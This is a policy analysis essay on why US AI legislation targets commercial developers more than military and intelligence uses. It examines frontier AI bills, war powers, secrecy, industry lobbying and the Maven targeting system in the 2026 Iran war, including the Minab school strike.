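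Committee jurisdiction explains why a bill labelled "AI safety" often contains nothing on the military. It is a poor explanation for why Congress has enacted so few restrictions on military AI. The armed services committees can get restrictions enacted more easily because they produce a defence law every year, while the commerce committees have no annual bill on companies. If committee structure were decisive, military AI should have more federal restrictions than chatbots do.

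### Do the frontier AI bills bind the government?

The main federal AI proposals of 2026 concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. All of them put their main duties on developers.

The first was a House draft published in June, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing risk. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, and could override several state laws on developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in California's and New York's frontier laws, which also regulate developers. The draft therefore followed the states in treating AI safety mainly as a problem for companies.

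The U.S. House of Representatives' more detailed *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would make developers assess "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The bill puts no duty on agencies that use AI. Its strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending, so an agency that trained its own model would almost certainly not be subject to them.

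The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the military used a company's model to plan a lawful air strike that killed 60 people, the company wouldn't have to treat such a strike as a catastrophic risk when it assessed the model. Sponsors could reasonably reply that a software company is in no position to judge military operations. But few statutes define what the military may lawfully do with AI, so the exclusion covers a great deal.

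Mass surveillance would fall outside the bill even if it were illegal. To count as catastrophic, an incident must involve certain weapons, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An agency's use of AI to track millions of people would normally involve none of these.

A smaller clause affects models on classified networks. Developers would normally have to publish a report, including risk assessments, when they release a new model. If they first supply the model under a confidentiality agreement for national security reasons, they could send the report to the Commerce Department and delay publication until they release the model more widely. The report on a model built only for intelligence agencies might never be published, although at least one official outside those agencies would receive it.

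The FRONTIER Act does restrict the executive in one respect, for the benefit of AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a temporary order would expire after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, no federal official could use any other method to restrict a model on those grounds, and the bill's text applies that rule to the president too. So the bill's drafters were willing to limit the president's power over AI companies, but not the government's power to use their products.

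The secretary would report these orders to the commerce and judiciary committees but not to the armed services or intelligence committees, even though an order might remove a model that soldiers or intelligence analysts depend on. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the bill's original leaders, sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were competing by December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and could limit how fast those companies increase their models' capabilities. All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

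The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no rule for agencies that use AI. That omission is weak evidence about the details of long bills, but it matches how the sponsors describe them. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "the companies write their own rules", which is also largely true of security agencies.

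These bills would affect the government indirectly. The Pentagon buys many of the same models as everyone else, so testing before release could make its systems safer. But testing would not determine whether an officer may use a model to choose targets or monitor a protest. The bills therefore fit the complaint that AI legislation neglects state uses, although catastrophic risks go well beyond what most people would call consumer protection.

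### The president's military powers

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. Defenders of presidential power argue that Congress therefore can't tell commanders how to fight. On this view, a law requiring an officer to approve each target would interfere with a decision that belongs to the president. Legislators who accept this argument may leave military AI to executive rules, and even those who doubt it may expect a veto or years in court.

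But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to pay for the armed forces and to make rules for their "Government and Regulation". In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that presidents have the least power when they act against the will of Congress. In 2006 the Court ruled against President George W. Bush's military trials for detainees, partly because the trials violated a statute.

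Congress has used its powers over weapons and security agencies many times. The table lists five examples.

| Law | What it restricted | What led to it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States without an order from a special court | Press reports and a Senate investigation of domestic spying | Congress loosened it in 2008 |
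| Anti-satellite test ban, 1985 | Tests of an Air Force missile against objects in space | A debate over an arms race with the Soviet Union | The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988 |
| Ban on developing low-yield nuclear weapons, 1993 | Research that could lead to the production of small nuclear weapons | The end of the Cold War | Congress repealed it in 2003 |
| Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | Cruel treatment of prisoners, and military interrogation methods not in the Army's manual | Photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq | Congress extended the manual to the CIA in 2015 |
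| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 | The power that the law had narrowed expired in 2020 |

The two weapons laws are the closest parallels to AI legislation, and the president's powers did not prevent either of them. Both controlled what the military could develop or test, which Congress can do through the military's budget. A statute on testing autonomous weapons or a ban on buying a particular system would have the same firm legal basis.

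A rule on how soldiers fight is more open to challenge. When Bush signed the 2005 ban on cruel treatment, he said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, which many lawyers took as a claim that he could sometimes ignore it. No court has settled exactly where the boundary between Congress's powers and the president's lies. Congress has long set general rules for how soldiers behave, so a general requirement that a person approve attacks looks safer than a law forbidding AI in one particular battle.

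After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without the court orders required by the 1978 surveillance law, even though Congress had specified that the law's procedures were the exclusive means for such surveillance. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. In 2008 Congress made much of it legal and protected the telephone companies that had cooperated. The constitutional argument is therefore a weak explanation for why Congress doesn't legislate, though it better explains why its laws sometimes fail to constrain the president.

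### The double black box

Secrecy could prevent Congress from acting even where it has the power to. The law professor Ashley Deeks (2025) describes this problem in *The Double Black Box*. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to explain. The outer box is classification, which keeps the public and most legislators from learning how security agencies use the system.

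An intelligence agency might use software to rank thousands of travellers by how likely they are to be foreign agents. The analyst who receives a name may not know which flights, payments or phone calls produced the score, and people outside the agency may not know the ranking exists. A traveller who misses a flight because of the ranking can't challenge the score or the decision to use it.

Secrecy denies legislators both information about state systems and political reward for regulating them. A member of an intelligence committee might learn about a harmful system but be forbidden to describe it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he couldn't tell them what the interpretation was. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records four years later, after Edward Snowden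 had made it public.

The older cases fit this account well. The laws on wiretaps, cruel treatment and phone records all followed disclosures that officials had not wanted. They passed between about twenty months and four years after the first major press reports. If that pace is normal, it is too early to treat the lack of a statute on AI targeting as proof that Congress will never pass one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public less than a year ago.

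The weapons laws are harder to explain through secrecy, since neither followed a leak. Congress knew about the anti-satellite missile because it had to fund it, and the tests were hard to hide. An AI system may be less visible in a budget, because an agency can add it to an existing software contract and an update can change what it does without a new purchase.

Classification also hides particular operations better than whole technologies. Members of Congress know that the Pentagon uses Maven to help find targets. A senator doesn't need a secret target list to propose that officers have enough time to check each name, yet Congress has enacted no such rule. Secrecy can explain why legislators lack evidence about how often the software is wrong, but not why they don't demand that evidence by law.

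Congress already regulates some secret activities. Special judges hear requests for intelligence wiretaps behind closed doors. The president must approve each covert action in writing and inform the intelligence committees. In a 2023 *Lawfare* article, Deeks discussed the covert action law as a possible model for regulating AI in national security.

Those procedures address government secrecy, but not the opacity of the AI system itself. A judge can ask an agent why the government suspects a particular person, but when a system ranks thousands of people, there may be no one who can explain each person's rank. A law on such systems would probably have to regulate their error rates, their data and what officials may do with a score. Such a law is harder to write than a warrant requirement, which might account for some of the delay in legislating.

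Secrecy also makes the imbalance look larger than it is. Intelligence bills often come with classified annexes, which may contain instructions on AI that researchers can't count. The public couldn't rely on such instructions for protection, but they would mean that Congress had paid more attention to state uses of AI than its published laws show.

### Are governments reluctant to bind themselves?

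A government gains little from limiting its own agencies. When it restricts a chatbot company, it gets the credit while the company bears the burden. Restricting its intelligence service deprives it of a tool, and voters may blame it for the next attack. If this argument is right, we would expect governments to prefer executive rules to statutes, and to resist statutes most strongly on security.

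The argument that governments avoid limiting their own powers fits the EU better than the United States. The governments that approve EU laws in the Council also direct armies and intelligence services, so France was in effect voting on limits to its own powers when it insisted on the AI Act's security exemption. In the United States, Congress writes the law and the president has to follow it, so the law mostly restricts a different branch from the one that wrote it.

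Congress has sometimes limited the executive even when the president's own party held the majority. If self-interest decided the matter, such limits would come mainly when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House when the 1978 surveillance law and the 1993 nuclear weapons ban passed. A Republican Congress passed the 2005 ban on cruel treatment over the objections of a Republican White House. The Senate had supported the ban 90 to 9, more than enough to override a veto.

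Later events support the argument more clearly. The 2005 law limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual but did not cover the CIA. Congress passed a bill in 2008 that would have extended the limit to the CIA, and President Bush vetoed it. President Obama then imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009. Congress made it a statute in November 2015, after the executive had followed it for almost seven years.

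The CIA's exclusion from the 2005 law resembles the treatment of security agencies in AI law. The CIA, the more secret body, kept more freedom and accepted a permanent limit only after a president had already given that freedom up. This suggests that Congress finds it easiest to turn an existing executive rule into a statute. Schiff took that approach when he proposed holding weapons to the Pentagon's own ethical principles, as did the Senate committee when it reused the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

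Executive branches sometimes want legal limits on their own powers. The Ford and Carter administrations both supported a law on intelligence wiretaps, partly because agents and telephone companies wanted to be sure they were acting legally. Companies that supply AI to the Pentagon might want similar certainty now, as might officers who worry about being blamed for a machine's mistake.

Governments' reluctance to accept limits also doesn't explain why they bind some of their agencies and not others. Texas put more of its AI act's duties on public bodies than on business. The EU restricted the police while exempting intelligence services. Elected politicians lose some control whenever they bind an agency, so their choice probably depends on how dangerous they think the limit would be and how likely anyone is to discover an abuse.

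The next Congress will be a useful test. Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will take control in January 2027. Democrats will have more reason than the current majority to restrict President Trump's security agencies, but to do so by statute they will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

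## Does lobbying explain the pattern?

AI companies spend heavily to influence American lawmakers, and some of them sell to the armed forces as well as to the public. Critics therefore suspect that lobbying helps explain why AI laws restrict consumer products more often than military and intelligence uses. That suspicion contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Companies lobby to keep their government contracts free of rules. The best evidence would be a company opposing a specific limit and lawmakers then dropping it.
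- Companies steer lawmakers towards narrow consumer bills. Researchers would have to find companies promoting such bills in place of broader ones, and lawmakers who would otherwise have regulated state uses.
- Advocates of stricter rules lack money or access in defence policy. A comparison of both sides' spending, meetings and testimony on the same defence bill would test this.

One claim can be true without the others. For example, companies might have great influence over how the Pentagon buys software but almost none over what state legislators do about chatbots.

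### What a lobbying form shows

Federal law requires lobbyists to register their clients and file a report every quarter. The report lists the client, the general subjects, the bills or specific issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the amount of money involved. It doesn't have to include whether the client supported or opposed a bill, which legislators the lobbyists met, or whether the lobbying changed anything.

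A first registration contains even less information. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, describes one for Palantir that gives "Defense" as the only subject and names no bill, specific issue or amount. One of the lobbyists used to work for Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. The form doesn't show whether Palantir wanted to weaken the proposed rules on targeting software, sell more of the software, or do something else.

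Quarterly reports also give a single total for all the subjects a client lobbied on. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates that nine AI firms' spending on defence-specific lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Such estimates depend on how researchers divide the totals, so the increase is more certain than its exact size.

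### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, Bloomberg Government found. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

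The table compares technology companies with defence suppliers. Its figures come from Legis1, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (which reports *Financial Times* figures), and *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

| Company | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First half of 2026 | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
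| Microsoft | First half of 2026 | About $5 million | Digi.no |
| Palantir | First half of 2026 | $4.06 million | Legis1 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| Lockheed Martin | 2025 | $11.7 million | Toh and Ayoub |
| RTX | 2025 | $10.6 million | Toh and Ayoub |
| Palantir | 2025 | $4.4 million | Toh and Ayoub |
| Anduril | 2025 | $1.7 million | Toh and Ayoub |

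These counts don't fully agree. Legis1's amounts for Palantir's last three quarters of 2025 total $4.48 million, more than Toh and Ayoub's figure for the whole year. Even so, Palantir clearly spends more on federal lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic, although few consumers use its products.

Federal lobbying totals are weak evidence about state laws, because each state keeps its own lobbying records. Companies also spend money at the state level. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites *New York Times* reporting that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI.

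In federal elections, most of the AI money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

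Donors gave more than these groups spent. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Not all of that paid for campaigning. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

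Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on advanced AI models. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the general election lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) similarly found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, but that in the races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates.

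Both AI political spending networks are fighting over rules for companies. The super PACs supported by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen's firm chiefly want to block state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Neither network's main aims concern how armies or intelligence services use AI. Voters chose the new Congress only in November 2026, so this spending can't explain laws passed before then, except by making legislators afraid of becoming targets.

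### Laws that companies failed to stop

Most new AI laws, including many that the industry opposed, regulate the products of the richest companies. If lobbying money decided which uses of AI lawmakers restrict, one would expect those products to be among the least regulated.

The industry's most ambitious attempt to stop state AI laws failed in 2025. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. The technology industry also supported a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, which Congress hasn't passed, that would let companies seek waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

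Some of the state laws that followed are severe. Oregon lets individuals sue over breaches of its chatbot law. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, with damages of $150,000 in private lawsuits. Engine objects to both laws on behalf of startups. A major developer challenged California's law on disclosing training data, but a federal court declined to block it.

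Lobbying may still explain part of the pattern, because companies can block one defence bill in Congress much more easily than chatbot bills in fifty states. But this explanation relies as much on the division of legal powers as on lobbying. Companies may also spend more because lawmakers are threatening to regulate them, so high spending can be a sign of weakness. POGO notes that the recent increase in spending came as AI faced criticism from across the political spectrum.

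### How lobbying changes what a law requires

Companies have had more success weakening consumer-facing laws than stopping them. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to manage risks, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notice and disclosure and that only the attorney general can enforce. Engine attributes the change to sustained legal and political pressure, including a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined. Company lobbying was therefore one of several causes, and nobody has measured its share.

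New York's law on advanced AI models changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after securing amendments that brought it close to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Both states kept their bills on the same subject but weakened the requirements. If lobbying had steered lawmakers towards consumer harms, one would expect to find a proposal on government use that companies had persuaded them to drop in favour of a consumer bill, but neither case contains one. In Texas, the narrowing instead left more duties on public bodies than on companies. When companies weaken the rules on themselves, they reduce the gap between restrictions on companies and those on the state.

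Endorsements are harder to interpret than opposition. In early 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

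Illinois instead passed SB 315, and OpenAI endorsed that too. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

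OpenAI had opposed similar bills before, and it may have endorsed this one because it expected some law to pass and preferred one that closely followed the rules in California and New York. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the company had changed its mind or that the bill was harmless. Engine reports that OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. Large developers can also afford audits more easily than small ones. The endorsement is good evidence that OpenAI could accept the law, but not that the company wrote it.

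There is documented evidence that company pressure has helped to narrow consumer-facing laws, but the claim that companies steer lawmakers away from state uses and towards consumer bills is unsupported. The companies in these disputes argued about liability, audits and fines, and a complete victory for any of them would not have changed the rules on police or military use of AI.

### What defence suppliers asked for

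Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, have more at stake in defence policy than most AI companies. Palantir earned $903 million and Anduril $912 million from US defence contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. In a typical year of the preceding decade, Palantir's defence revenue grew by 54% and Anduril's by 143%. Both entered the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's list of the world's 100 largest arms makers in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026). Google could give up its Maven contract in 2018 with little loss of income, but Anduril has few customers outside government.

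These suppliers have openly asked for looser purchasing rules. Much of their effort concerns "other transaction" agreements, contracts that are exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and cost disclosure. In Senate testimony in 2023, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, urged the Pentagon to use them more. A coalition of defence software companies made the same case to the Senate Armed Services Committee that year, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted the agreements in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made them one of two default methods for buying software.

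The Pentagon had wanted many of the same changes for years, even though the sequence looks like successful lobbying. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, before Hegseth took office. Congress had encouraged this growth through the defence policy law for 2016, which let the Pentagon move a successful prototype directly into production. At the time, officials were trying to attract technology companies that didn't need their business. A former Pentagon purchasing specialist quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer". Many officials already thought they had to offer what suppliers were pressing for.

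Rules on purchasing also differ from rules on use. Requiring vendors to disclose their costs makes the government less likely to overpay, while requiring officers to have enough time to check each target makes civilians less likely to die. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, like Toh and Ayoub, mostly describes requests about purchasing, which don't show that a company got Congress to drop a limit on targeting.

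Lobbying may affect rules on state use less directly. Emile Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies present too much regulation as a danger to national security. That argument could discourage paperwork requirements as well as limits on targeting. Vendors have also resisted voluntary checks. According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 Pentagon review found that contractors often left basic details about their algorithms out of the worksheets meant to show that they followed the department's ethical principles.

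Industry influence is much clearer in provisions that promote government use of AI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission on AI and national security that Congress set up in 2018. More than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021. Schmidt drew criticism for pushing for faster adoption of military AI while investing in AI startups through a venture capital firm. The commission's success helps explain why federal law contains so many provisions that promote government AI, but it does less to explain why so few restrict it.

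### AI provisions in the defence bill

The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 includes several provisions that vendors have good reason to dislike. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the bill requires competition when the Pentagon buys AI and cloud computing, and forbids contractors to train commercial products on the Pentagon's information. It also stops companies from buying back their own shares if they aren't meeting the Pentagon's performance needs. All of these provisions had support from both parties.

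Contractors may still defeat some of the committee's provisions in the final negotiations. Its text would also make it easier for the military to repair its own equipment without relying on the manufacturer. Both chambers included similar repair provisions in their defence bills for 2026, but negotiators dropped them after contractors' trade groups lobbied against them. This is close to the kind of evidence that would support the claim about government contracts, although it concerns repairs rather than AI.

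AI companies also stand to gain from the defence bill in ways that have little to do with defence. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption would change how companies may work together without affecting how the military may use their products.

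The evidence shows that defence suppliers lobby for looser purchasing rules and often get them. They plausibly also discourage limits on how soldiers and intelligence officers use AI, but the evidence does not support the further claim that their lobbying is why Congress has enacted so few of those limits.

### Movement between vendors and the government

Defence suppliers have unusually good access to the people who write the rules. Palantir has hired a former Democratic senator and the former chief of staff to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries as lobbyists (Shaw, 2026, *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree*). Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, heads its defence business. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) identifies many other hires from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. It also describes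 people moving regularly between Palantir and the Pentagon unit that brings commercial technology into the military.

People also move from companies into government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025. The Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in defence technology, joined the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board in 2026.

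Obadal promised to give up the remaining Anduril shares and stay out of most decisions affecting the company's finances, and the Army says the four executives will have no role in its contracts. The military also needs people who understand AI, and many of them work for companies that sell it. But a former executive can obey every conflict-of-interest rule and still bring the industry's view that the Pentagon moves too slowly.

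Political donations go to members of the same committees. Military Times (2026) reported that the defence sector had given members of Congress nearly $5 million in 2026 by May, with plenty of it going to those who can influence the defence bill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that contributions from nine AI firms and their employees to the members who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

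Factories can matter as much as donations. Older contractors spread production across many congressional districts, and Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be copying them. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee is from Mississippi, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, is from Rhode Island. But the planned factory in his state evidently didn't stop Reed from co-writing the bill on testing autonomous weapons that became the basis of the committee's framework.

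There is no comparable record of what advocates of stricter rules spend on defence policy. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, so they can raise money for other causes. The Senate committee also adopted much of what they wanted on testing and human control, so they aren't shut out of Congress. The vendors' access is documented, but the claim that their opponents lack money or access is only plausible. Counting the witnesses at armed services hearings on AI since 2018 by employer would be an easy way to test part of that claim.

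### Suppliers that wanted limits

Some of the pressure for limits on military AI has come from inside the industry. Anthropic lost business by refusing the Pentagon's demands. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse similar demands, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. OpenAI has said its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

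Companies' own limits on how their AI is used can disappear when business interests change. In 2025, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. In 2026, Google and OpenAI both signed agreements to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. One company's limits also don't bind others, and other companies continued the work on the Pentagon's Project Maven after Google left.

This gives a company that wants limits a commercial reason to prefer a statute to a contract clause, because no supplier can win a contract by agreeing to a use that Congress has banned. AI companies therefore may not always oppose rules on their government customers. Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, but its disclosure forms don't show how much of the money, if any, went toward asking Congress for limits on military AI.

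## What does the imbalance mean for oversight?

The imbalance in AI law matters most if the uses with the fewest rules can also do the most harm. Whether they can depends on how one measures harm. Critics tend to assume that military and police uses are more harmful than chatbots because uses such as air strikes kill people directly. However, parents have sued over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and far more people use chatbots than will ever be military targets.

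### Five measures of consequence

A deployment of AI is consequential to the extent that people's lives, freedom or livelihoods depend on it. Five measures cover most of what that involves:

- **Severity:** how badly the system can harm one person.
- **Reach:** how many people it affects.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the harm.
- **Coercion:** whether people can refuse to deal with the system.
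- **Redress:** whether victims can find out what happened and get a remedy.

Consumer AI has the widest reach, with more than a billion users. If one user in a million came to serious harm each year, that would be 1,000 people, several times the death toll of the worst known strike of the 2026 Iran war, but at one in 20 million it would be 50. Nobody knows the true rate, so it's impossible to tell from reach alone which use does more damage.

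Targeting software ranks highest on severity because each decision it informs may kill someone. The ranking by reversibility is less clear. A suicide after months of chatbot conversations is as irreversible as a death in an air strike, while officials can release someone they detained after a wrong face match.

State uses of AI differ most from consumer products in coercion and redress. People can't opt out of a missile strike the way an adult can delete a chatbot, though a lonely teenager who depends on the chatbot may find that much harder. The parents who sued Character.AI could identify the company and take it to court, which most victims of a military strike abroad can't do.

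Those two measures deserve extra weight on questions of oversight. Even where no AI law applies, companies face some pressure from lawsuits and the loss of customers, while security agencies face much less of either. Neither this difference nor the MIT study's expert ratings, which concern risks to each sector, show that state uses cause more harm in total.

### Maven in the Iran war

The US military relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested munitions and angles of attack.

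US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Just Security says the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven. It also cites Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, which counted 17,000 targets of US and Israeli forces in 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict".

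A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers didn't necessarily spend that long on each, because many people worked at once and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. Judging the quality of review requires knowing how many people checked the targets and how many minutes they had for each. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either figure.

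The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat information to air crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A general limit on fast military AI would put that benefit at risk, so a rule would have to distinguish warnings to air crews from decisions about whom to attack.

### The strike on the Minab school

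On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children. Earlier reports gave higher totals; in March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths.

The school stood beside a military base and had once been part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that its watchtowers were gone and that it had a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

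Reporters have given several accounts of why nobody corrected the label:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because military systems weren't connected, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, and said that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
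- People rather than AI were to blame, according to the former officials and others whom Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, interviewed within three weeks of the attack.
- Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven all contributed. Bloomberg reported this in September, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French site Developpez.

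Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Most of these accounts are compatible. An old label could have entered a fast system, an analyst's correction could have stayed in another database, and hurried officers could have skipped a warning that the record was old. Palantir's denial and the investigators' reported findings could also both be true, because software can work as designed while its users trust it too much. But nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have reason to shift the blame.

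American forces made similar mistakes before they had such software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A law that dealt only with AI errors might therefore not have saved the school, whereas a requirement to recheck old target records before an attack might have, whatever software the planners used.

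There is also little evidence that AI has made targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, examined the military's early experiments with AI in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm, which increased in that period. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or location of strikes, but it counts against the assumption that better software will protect civilians without further rules.

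The Pentagon has published very little about the Minab school strike, though it opened a formal investigation in March. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026).

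In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

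### Face recognition by immigration agents

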